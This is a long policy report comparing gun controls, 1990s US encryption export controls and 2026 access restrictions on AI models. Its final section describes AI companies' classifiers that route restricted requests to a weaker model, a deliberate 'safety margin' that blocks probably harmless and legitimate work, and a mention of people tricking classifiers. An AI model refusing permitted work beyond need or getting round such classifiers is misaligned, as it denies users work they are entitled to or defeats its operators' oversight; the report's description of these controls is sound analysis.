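InDaily's *Did government gun buybacks reduce the number of gun deaths in Australia?* (2017) reports several other results. A 2006 paper found fewer gun suicides than the earlier trend predicted but no change in gun homicides. A 2016 analysis found that gun suicides and gun homicides both declined faster after 1996. However, suicides and homicides without guns also began to decline faster, so gun laws probably did not cause all of the improvement.

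Another study that Degli Esposti and colleagues reviewed found the opposite pattern. It compared Australia with a synthetic Australia built from 28 other countries, and found that homicides fell significantly after the buyback but suicides did not. The findings may conflict partly because this study counted suicides by every method. Gun suicides could have fallen steeply with little change in the total if many people switched to another method, or if guns had accounted for too few suicides to affect the total.

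The result for mass shootings looks strongest. Australia had 13 shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years up to Port Arthur, then none for 22 years. At the old rate, there would have been about 16 in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a million. But that calculation assumes that the shootings are independent, and mass killers imitate one another. New Zealand, which had not banned semi-automatic rifles as Australia had, also went more than twenty years without such a shooting, until 2019. A change in both countries unrelated to the law might explain some of the lull.

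Ramchand and Saunders reviewed these studies for RAND in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*. They judge the evidence most consistent with a reduction in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, but acknowledge that all three were already declining before the agreement.

Enforcement has also slipped since 1996. Predavec and colleagues found that Australians now own more guns than ever, and that the country still had no national register in May 2025. In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. One held a licence and had six registered guns. New South Wales then limited most owners to four guns, and in January 2026 the federal parliament approved another national buyback.

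### What screening costs lawful buyers

The FBI does not charge dealers for a federal background check, and a buyer with no record and an uncommon name waits only a few minutes. A private seller who has to go through a dealer typically pays $25 to $50. Permit fees and waiting times vary far more. Illinois charges $10 for a card that lasts ten years. A New York City handgun licence costs $340 plus about $88 for fingerprints, which can be enough to keep a poor applicant from getting one, and officials may take six months to decide.

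Delay can matter most to people who have an urgent and legitimate need for a gun to protect themselves. Carol Bowne of New Jersey had a restraining order against a former partner and applied for a permit in April 2015. In early June, after the state's 30-day limit had passed without a police decision, the man stabbed her to death outside her home. Nobody can know whether a gun would have saved her, and a gun in the home also increases the risk of suicide. Napoletano notes that research on defensive gun use is so thin that RAND lists it among the major gaps, so this part of the harm from excluding legitimate buyers is almost unmeasured.

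Some refusals are mistakes. The buyer may share a name and date of birth with a barred person, or a court may never have recorded that it dropped a charge. A refused buyer can ask the FBI for the reason and challenge it, often by sending fingerprints. In early 2016 the FBI had a backlog of about 7,100 appeals because it had moved the staff who handled them to new background checks. A 2018 law gives the FBI 60 days to decide an appeal. To avoid the same error at later purchases, people who are repeatedly mistaken for somebody else can also have the FBI keep their details on file and give them a personal number to use when they buy.

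There is dispute over how many refusals are wrong. GAO found that federal checks led to about 112,000 refusals in the 2017 fiscal year. ATF passed about 12,700 of them to its field offices for investigation, and federal prosecutors brought 12 cases. Prosecutors are reluctant to bring cases in which nobody obtained a gun, and a barred person may have misunderstood the form, so the lack of prosecutions does little to support the claim by some gun-rights advocates that most refused buyers were innocent. It is better evidence of weak deterrence, since a barred buyer who lies to a dealer runs almost no risk beyond losing the sale.

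### The constitutional test

Unlike a buyer of cold medicine, an American gun buyer has a constitutional right at stake. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court held that if the Second Amendment covers what a person wants to do, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Judges may not uphold a law merely because its benefits outweigh its burdens, so even excellent evidence that a permit requirement saves lives would not be enough to uphold it.

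The Court softened the *Bruen* test in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), which upheld the ban on guns for people under domestic violence restraining orders. A modern law must resemble older laws in principle but need not match one exactly. In *Bruen*, the Court had left room for permits that go to everyone who meets fixed criteria, but warned that long waits or exorbitant fees could make them unlawful.

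Lower courts have reached different conclusions about laws that delay gun purchases. A federal appeals court upheld Maryland's handgun licence in 2024, though it can take about 30 days to obtain. In 2025 another federal appeals court found that New Mexico's seven-day waiting period was probably unconstitutional.

### Guns from kits and files

All this screening depends on the buyer having to get a finished gun from somebody else. Federal law generally lets people make a gun for their own use without a licence, a background check or a serial number, as long as they are not barred from having one. For most of the twentieth century this hardly mattered, because few people had the skill. Then companies began to sell kits of nearly finished parts, which anyone could order online because, the companies argued, a kit was not yet a firearm.

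Police sent ATF about 1,600 suspected home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Some of the increase came from police learning to recognise and report these guns, but a twelvefold rise in four years is too steep for that to be the only cause. Attempts to trace these guns nearly always fail because they have no serial number that could link them to a sale.

In 2022 ATF ruled that a kit counts as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun. Sellers would need a licence, and would have to put serial numbers on the kits and run background checks on buyers. Manufacturers and gun owners sued, arguing that the rule went beyond the text of the 1968 Gun Control Act. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, decided in March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people often name an unfinished object after what it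 is meant to become, and that the Act expressly covers weapons that someone can readily convert to fire. Because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, the Court needed to find only that the Act clearly covers some kits. It did not decide how unfinished a part must be to fall outside the Act.

Recoveries rose from about 25,800 in 2022 to about 27,500 in 2023. Growth slowed sharply but did not stop after the rule took effect in August 2022. People had already bought large numbers of kits, and a gun can take years to reach the police, so these figures cannot yet show how well the rule works.

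A kit is still a physical product, with a seller who can screen buyers. With 3D printing, much of what the maker needs is a computer file, and the printer and materials are ordinary goods. In 2013 a Texas company, Defense Distributed, posted the design of a printable pistol. The State Department ordered it to take the files down under arms export rules, because foreigners could download them. By then people had downloaded the design about 100,000 times, and copies stayed online elsewhere. In 2018 the government settled the company's lawsuit and agreed to let it publish, but a group of states persuaded a federal judge to block the change. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has required a licence to post certain gun files openly online. Defense Distributed argues that the files are speech, a claim courts first considered in disputes over encryption code.

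Printed guns are still a small share of the guns that police recover. Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control group, collected figures from about 20 police departments, which recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. The departments are not a representative sample, and they may have become better at recognising printed parts.

States have begun to regulate the files and machines used to make guns. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give gun files to anyone without a manufacturer's licence. A 2025 California law extends liability to people who help others make guns illegally, including by distributing files. From July 2026, a second California law bars dealers from selling new pistols that a common conversion device can turn into machine guns. This moves the point of control back to the manufacturer, who can change the design.

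In early 2026 legislators in California, New York and Washington proposed requiring 3D-printer companies to build in software that recognises gun parts and blocks their printing. This would put the control in the printer itself, where it would work only as long as the printer's owner left the software in place. The software would also have to distinguish gun parts from harmless objects of similar shape.

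## Encryption exports and the control of information

Anyone can copy a gun file and send it abroad for free. Before the disputes over those files, American officials had faced the same problem with encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Businesses and individuals need encryption to protect their data from thieves, but criminals, terrorists and foreign armies use it too. For decades the United States tried to slow the spread of strong encryption by controlling exports, a policy that opponents of controls on AI models often cite as a failure.

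A key is a secret number, which computers store as a string of ones and zeros called bits. Someone who intercepts a scrambled message can try every possible key until one produces readable text. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a well-designed system with a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to break as one with a 40-bit key. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress commissioned, describes how a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 computer. At that machine's speed of 830,000 keys a second, trying every key would take:

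| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | About 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | About 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁵ years |

A thousand such machines would need a thousandth of the time, so 56 bits protected less against a rich attacker than the table suggests. Public-key encryption lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. It needs much longer keys for the same protection, and a 512-bit public key was weak even in the 1990s.

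### From munition to ordinary export

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had the most advanced encryption largely to itself. Then academics began to publish their own work. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe how the NSA sought legal power over this research but got only a proposal that researchers voluntarily show it their papers. Diffie co-invented public-key encryption, and both he and Landau worked for a computer company, Sun Microsystems. In their account, officials found that they could still use export law to control what companies sold.

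The US government classed encryption as a munition, so an exporter needed a State Department licence that named the product and the customer. The department could take as long as it liked and refuse without giving a reason, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department, which controlled goods with both civilian and military uses, had to decide on licence applications within 120 days. It also had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get an equivalent from a source outside the export-control regime.

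The NSA advised on licences and had great influence over them, but the State Department sometimes refused exports that the NSA would have allowed. In one case a US bank wanted to use encryption at its branch in China. The State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract.

The rules made exceptions for banking and for products that only confirmed a user's identity. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a software company, agreed on quick approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits and public keys of up to 512 bits. To qualify, a company had to encrypt a test message and send the result to the State Department. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

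Officials then offered to allow stronger encryption if they could keep a way to read it. The 1993 Clipper plan would have used 80-bit keys and left copies with federal agencies, but few people wanted the product. In October 1996 the government announced that companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery". With key recovery, a third party would hold a spare key that police could obtain with legal authority.

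The same policy moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the Justice Department gained a vote on these exports, and the usual requirement to consider whether comparable products were available abroad did not apply. According to Diffie and Landau, the staff who handled encryption also moved to Commerce, so many people expected little to change.

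The government soon gave up most of these controls:

- **1998:** It freed 56-bit products from the key-recovery condition and allowed stronger ones for banks, insurers, health organisations and, with some limits, online merchants in many countries.
- **January 2000:** It allowed exports of any key length to companies and individuals in nearly every country after a one-time review.
- **October 2000:** It removed most of the remaining restrictions on sales to 23 countries, including sales to their governments.

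By 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The administration changed the regulations itself and so avoided a law that would have removed its power to tighten them again.

The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) lists duties that remained: a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". Under today's lighter rules, many companies classify their own products and report once a year. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify the government only if the encryption method is non-standard. Exports to embargoed countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea still face tight restrictions.

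### Free software and printed code

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys much longer than the export rules allowed. Somebody else posted it to an internet discussion group, where people abroad could copy it. Federal investigators investigated for about three years whether Zimmermann had broken export law, then closed the case in January 1996 without filing charges.

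The National Research Council explained that officials cared about a program foreign experts could have written themselves because 20 million copies abroad might threaten national security, even though two would not. Export law took no account of how many people used a program, so officials had to treat even one free download as an arms export.

In 1995, while the investigation was still open, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not try to stop the book, and Diffie and Landau suggest that its publication may be why the case against Zimmermann ended. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed edition of a later version and released a working program.

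The State Department had made a similar distinction with *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. It allowed the export of the book, which had source code printed in it, but not of a disk with the same code. Cryptographers mocked the decision, pointing out that terrorists could type in the code from the book.

The National Research Council was more sympathetic, arguing that typing in the code took effort and could introduce errors, and that a policy of denial relies on several imperfect barriers. This argument works for a single person with a book, but once one person has typed the code correctly, everybody else can copy it. By contrast, a methamphetamine cook who gets around a precursor rule has to find more chemicals for the next batch.

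Companies could also avoid the controls lawfully. An American firm could sell a product without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and sell the product from a country with looser rules. Open-source programs made this easier, because anyone abroad could take the published code and add encryption to it.

### Key-breaking demonstrations

Other critics set out to show that the products permitted for export gave little protection. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke the 40-bit encryption on a test order sent to the online shop of Netscape, a browser company. He used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, and found the key in eight days after trying slightly more than half of the possibilities. Many universities and companies had that much computing power idle at night.

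The 56-bit limit lasted little longer. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a purpose-built machine that had cost less than $250,000. Two months later the government relaxed its rules on 56-bit products. By then, according to Diffie and Landau, customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys.

These demonstrations weakened the official claim that exportable products were good enough for lawful users, and they made foreign customers less willing to buy those products. The demonstrations did not give anyone strong encryption.

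### Surveys of foreign products

Critics also argued that the controls were pointless because foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 products used methods stronger than the 56-bit US standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of the survey's five authors worked for a company that sold encryption software.

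A long list of foreign encryption products does not show that the products worked. The NSA tested 28 foreign programs and found some less secure than their makers claimed, according to a government press release in the Federation of American Scientists' *PRD/NSC 48*. The NSA had its own reason to find fault, but the National Research Council found similar problems just by reading manuals. One British product accepted a single-character key. The council did not think comparable American products were any better on average. Hoffman and colleagues also judged foreign and American quality to be about equal, and *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (Wolfe, Cato Institute, 1998) argued that foreign products were as good or better.

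The surveys also gave little information about how many people used each product. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, email or word processor rather than installing a separate program, and American companies dominated the market for those products. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the Senate that these companies had few viable foreign competitors (Reinsch (1996), in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*). The controls therefore had much more effect on an ordinary office than on a terrorist group or foreign ministry willing to install a separate program.

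The United States could not rely on its dominance lasting. The exported versions of American browsers did not give German banks strong encryption, so the German company Brokat supplied it. Within four years Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Brokat had used encryption to win customers and then sold them other software, so encryption brought in 10 percent or less of its revenue.

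Some members of Congress supported a bill, discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing in 1999, that would have let companies export strong encryption as soon as foreign products of the same strength were generally available.

### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The State Department said this would require a licence, and Bernstein sued in 1995.

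A federal judge ruled the next year that source code counts as speech. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed and held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. That decision never became a binding precedent, although people often cite it as the one that ended the controls. The court withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never did because the government issued its new rules.

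Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that code mainly makes a computer do something. In April 2000 a different appeals court reversed that decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

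Another challenger, Philip Karn, had lost in a trial court over the *Applied Cryptography* disk. The Congressional Research Service observes that the outcome generally depended on whether judges saw the code as expression or as a working tool. The Supreme Court never settled the question, and the rulings for Bernstein and Junger concerned source code, not programs ready to run.

The lawsuits probably had more effect on policy than on legal doctrine. Diffie and Landau report that the government was pleased when Bernstein's case was declared moot, because it feared that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code altogether.

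### Lost sales

American companies described the controls mainly as a loss of business, and trade groups published large estimates:

| Organisation | Interest | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association | Software companies | $160 million in known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance | Software companies | $6–9 billion of revenue at risk in 1993 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Computer makers | $3–6 billion of encryption sales at risk in 2000, plus $30–60 billion of related computer systems |
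| Economic Strategy Institute | Think tank | $35–96 billion in losses over five years from 1998 |

*The National Research Council quotes the first three estimates. Gillogly and McCullagh report the low and high figures from the fourth.*

The range is enormous partly because lost sales are hard to define. A foreign customer might reject an American bid because of weak encryption, price, or both. Someone who wants a spreadsheet with strong encryption may buy the whole spreadsheet elsewhere, so one missing feature can cost the seller the full price of the product. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It settled on a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year and expected that to grow.

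The Economic Strategy Institute's study was the first systematic estimate from outside the technology industry, according to its main author (Gillogly 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*). Its high figure of $96 billion comes to about $19 billion a year (McCullagh 1998, *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*). By comparison, the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* put the immediate economic loss from US export controls at between $500 million and $14 billion. It warned that lost sales usually overstate the loss to the economy, because the workers and money that would have produced the exports can produce something else. The two estimates do not cover exactly the same things, but the comparison makes $96 billion look much too high.

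The government probably underestimated companies' losses from the export controls. Reinsch told the Senate that the effect on general-purpose software had been "minimal so far", though many makers of specialised security products could sell only in the United States. The department had sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies and received 36 replies. Reinsch concluded that many firms could not or would not put a number on their losses. Some may also have been afraid to answer, as several companies would speak to the National Research Council only in confidence because they thought open criticism might hurt their next licence application.

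### Users left with weak encryption

The controls also harmed people who needed encryption but did not sell it, by limiting their access to it. Intruders apparently copied papers and computer files at one multinational company's support offices in China. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the site did not easily qualify for the informal exception for American-controlled firms. Another company asked to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Officials told it that approval would be a formality, but it was still waiting more than a year later.

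Official figures missed much of the effect of export controls on encryption products. The NSA pointed out that the government approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Companies replied that officials had warned them in preliminary talks which products would be rejected, so they never applied for those. They had also spent months negotiating changes to other products before the official review period began. Small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products.

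Many Americans got weak encryption as well, although no law limited what they could use within the United States. A typical US computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and two versions of a product cost more to sell and support than one. Netscape sold a strong version of its browser in shops but offered a 40-bit version for download, since foreigners could download it too. Most of its American users downloaded the 40-bit version because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped one version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module, which American customers could replace if they knew how.

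The weakening of American products was partly deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the administration had no power to restrict domestic encryption directly, so it used export rules to influence what companies sold at home. The FBI benefited because weaker encryption made wiretaps easier to read, but it also made people's data easier for criminals to steal.

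### Weak settings that outlived the rules

Browsers and web servers built in the 1990s had to communicate with exported software, so engineers gave them an "export" mode with short keys. Many operators left that mode on after the rules changed in 2000. Leaving it on seemed harmless because modern browsers normally requested stronger encryption.

In 2015 and 2016 researchers published three ways to exploit what remained:

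- **FREAK** let an attacker who controlled part of the connection trick a browser and server into using a 512-bit public key, which rented computers could by then break in hours. Roughly a third of secure web servers were vulnerable.
- **Logjam** did much the same to another method of agreeing on keys. It affected a little under a tenth of the most popular secure websites.
- **DROWN** used an obsolete protocol and its 40-bit export mode to attack connections that were otherwise up to date. About a third of secure servers were at risk.

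Export policy was only one of the causes. Operators had had fifteen years to turn off the old settings, and the protocol that DROWN exploited had other serious faults. There is little public evidence that criminals used any of the three attacks. Still, engineers had to find and repair a weakness that the government had once required, often on servers whose owners had never exported anything. Repealing a rule on precursor chemicals ends most of its burden on people buying cold medicine, but the weak encryption settings remained on computers around the world after the export rules were repealed.

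### Commerce and policing after 2000

Supporters of strong encryption often credit it with the growth of online trade. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that favours wide use of encryption, contrasts about $100 million of online business in 1994 with more than $300 billion of retail sales in 2014. Few shoppers would have entered their card numbers online if anyone could read them. But US online retail sales had already passed $25 billion in 2000, the year the main controls ended, so much of the proportional growth came while they were in force. Americans could get browsers with strong encryption before then, and fast internet connections and better shops also attracted customers.

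The United States did not lose its lead in software, as the industry had warned it would. Relaxing the export controls may have prevented the loss, or the warnings may have been exaggerated. Brokat, the best example of a foreign rival that the controls had helped, went bankrupt during the technology crash of 2001.

The government had justified the controls partly on law enforcement grounds. The Department of Commerce warned that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their communications. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came less than two years after the main rules ended, and Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the failure to prevent the attacks. Gregg got no support from the administration or other members of Congress and dropped the idea within weeks.

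Yearly figures from the federal courts show that until 2012, no American agency reported a wiretap in which encryption had stopped it from reading what it intercepted. In 2019, officials could not decipher the messages in more than 400 of roughly 3,200 authorised wiretaps. By then phone makers and messaging services had switched on strong encryption by default, so criminals no longer had to choose it.

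The evidence police lose to encryption is as hard to measure as lost sales. The FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in a single year, then admitted in 2018 that it had miscounted. The real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Investigators have gained location records, online backups and other evidence that did not exist in the 1990s, and they sometimes defeat encryption. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and by 2023 Europol had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests.

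### Whether the controls bought time

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that encryption would eventually spread whatever they did, and they wanted export controls to delay it. The controls did not keep strong encryption from people abroad who really wanted it, but they were meant only to gain a few years, so their repeal in 2000 is not evidence against them.

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, concede that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. They also explain why weak or rare encryption was valuable to the NSA, whose equipment had to keep or discard each intercepted message within a fraction of a second. If only a few messages are encrypted, the encryption itself marks them as interesting. Widespread encryption makes sorting too slow, even with 40-bit keys, because nobody can break every message to find out whether it matters.

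But success was easy for most of those forty years, because encryption was almost entirely a military technology until the 1970s and few civilians wanted it. The real test came in the 1990s. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, because American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales and foreign firms had not filled the gap. It also noted that few people used encryption even in the United States, where strong products were legal. Many users everywhere did not think about security.

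A simple equation separates the questions. In any one year,

**value of the delay = (s₀ − s₁) × V**

Here s₀ is the share of useful foreign messages that encryption would have made unreadable without the controls, s₁ is the share it made unreadable with them, and V is the value to the government of reading all of them. For a major power that designs its own codes, s₀ and s₁ are about equal, so the controls gained the government almost nothing. The benefit came from smaller governments, companies and careless criminals who used whatever encryption their software provided. In an invented example, if V was $5 billion a year and the controls kept an extra tenth of the messages readable, the benefit was $500 million a year.

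Encryption spread slowly after 2000, which suggests that the difference between s₀ and s₁ was fairly small. If export rules had been the main obstacle, the use of encryption should have jumped when they ended. In 2005 Diffie and Landau still described the protected share of the world's communications as minuscule, and browsers did not load half of all web pages over encrypted connections until around 2017. That rise followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, free security certificates for websites, and browser warnings about unprotected pages.

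A defender of the controls could answer that their effect outlasted the rules. Engineers settled much of the design of email and the web in the 1990s, when companies had good reason to leave encryption out, and adding it later was slow and expensive. If so, the controls delayed the spread of encryption for longer than their critics admit, which also left ordinary users exposed for longer.

The NSA's records could do much to settle the dispute. If they show what share of intercepted messages the agency could not read each year from about 1990 to 2010, broken down by type of target, researchers could check whether the trend changed after January 2000. They could also compare organisations that relied on exported American software with similar ones in countries where strong local products were common. To put a value on the messages, they would need to know which decisions the messages influenced.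 Most of this information is still secret.

Thirteen of the sixteen members of the National Research Council committee had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate encryption policy sensibly without the classified details. This conclusion was a judgement about future policy and did not measure what the controls had achieved. The committee recommended relaxing the controls in stages but keeping some of them to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt. It also advised immediately making 56-bit products easy to export. The government took two years to do so without a key-recovery condition, and by then a machine costing less than $250,000 could break 56-bit encryption.

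## Restrictions on AI models in force by late 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which had taken over regulating most encryption exports thirty years earlier, used export law to cut off access to two AI models. The order lasted less than three weeks. By late 2026, AI companies imposed most of the restrictions that users encountered.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offer their strongest models only as hosted models, so they control access mainly through the running service. Both companies also have trusted access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that the public can't get. The restrictions mostly concern hacking and biology.

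### One model in two forms

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names. Any paying customer can use Claude Fable, but only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The 5.2 versions, released in November 2026, work the same way. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to subscribers and developers (*Claude Fable 5.2*) and directs organisations interested in Mythos 5.2 to its verification programmes (*Claude Mythos 5.2*).

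The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model writes. If a classifier detects a restricted task, a weaker model, Claude Opus, answers instead. Vetted Mythos users get the same underlying model as everyone else, but the classifiers let more of their requests through.

A classifier cannot detect what a user intends. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. The margin also gives some protection against people who trick the classifiers, since a small failure is more likely to let through a harmless request than a dangerous one. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would block more legitimate work.

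Since version 5.1, Fable has been able to look for vulnerabilities in software but not to write code that exploits them. Requests for exploits go to Opus, as do requests for penetration testing, in which a company has someone try to break into its own systems. In biology, Fable answers everyday medical and educational questions, but Opus handles research and drug development.

Anthropic also sells some of the model's results without access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and list flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot tell Mythos to write an attack. Several security companies are building Mythos into their own products in the same way.

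### Anthropic's programme for security work

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave an early version of Mythos to a small group of organisations that protect critical software. Like the encryption controls, it was meant to gain time, in this case for members to find and fix flaws before attackers got models of similar ability. By early June, Anthropic had admitted more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, and organisations had spent two months lobbying to join.

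A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, at first gave vetted defenders fewer refusals on weaker models. Since October it has also covered Mythos and has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
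| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

*From Anthropic's description of the programme.*

Individual applicants show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

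Members must also protect their accounts, because anyone who stole one would gain the same capabilities. Even the lowest tier requires members to use a second form of login and frequently replace the digital keys that programs use to reach the model. Long-lived keys will no longer be allowed from 15 December 2026.

Red Team applicants must also attest that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they use. They need evidence that they work in the field, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small testing firm without such evidence can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. The US government helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access.

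Some activities stay blocked in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and attacks that knock a service offline. Approval for security work does not loosen the biology safeguards.

Approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude on a client's systems needs a second approval for each service. Its staff must operate the model and review the results before the client sees them. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers instruct the model directly.

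Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic also began keeping the data of ordinary Fable customers for 30 days when it launched Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Some organisations have an exemption. Anthropic is also introducing a system that stores the records on a customer's own cloud infrastructure and by default leaves any human review to the customer.

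An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says Anthropic may refuse an organisation if its main business is not defensive, if Anthropic cannot confirm who it is, or if a government could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because of the risk of diversion. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days, but the programme's published terms describe no appeal. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

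### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrated the programme's three levels of access with a publicly known software flaw. The ordinary model refused to write a demonstration attack using the flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote one for a test system, and a third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, could also try it on a live target. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, not to be better at hacking. The safeguards for vetted defenders still blocked tasks such as stealing passwords and breaking into other people's systems.

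By late November the programme was called Daybreak and had two tiers, Blue and Red, according to OpenAI's help centre. Individual adults, companies and governments can apply for Blue. Red covers advanced security testing and is limited to approved businesses, with a few exceptions. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval.

On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, Red users get fewer refusals than the general public, but Blue users do not. An independent researcher can therefore get fewer refusals on some older or smaller models but not on Astra. Anthropic's lowest tier is less restrictive because it lets a verified individual use Mythos 5.2, though only for defensive work.

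OpenAI may ask about an applicant's identity, organisation, security skills and planned work. It also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A large contract does not guarantee approval. Members may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. Reduced refusals are off by default. Approval does not exempt a member from data retention, which OpenAI handles separately.

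### Access for biologists

Biology is harder to divide into safe and dangerous tasks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, so at launch Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests.

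Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos with safeguards that permit more life sciences research, while the safeguards in other fields stay in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. It had enrolled the first participants by the release of Mythos 5.1 in September and planned to admit more.

OpenAI asks applicants for biology access to verify their identity and affiliation, and to show that their research fits their institution's mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. A scientist without an institution is therefore ineligible, even if the project is safe. OpenAI acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers".

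### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

The US government first tried to control AI models by restricting their export. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights.

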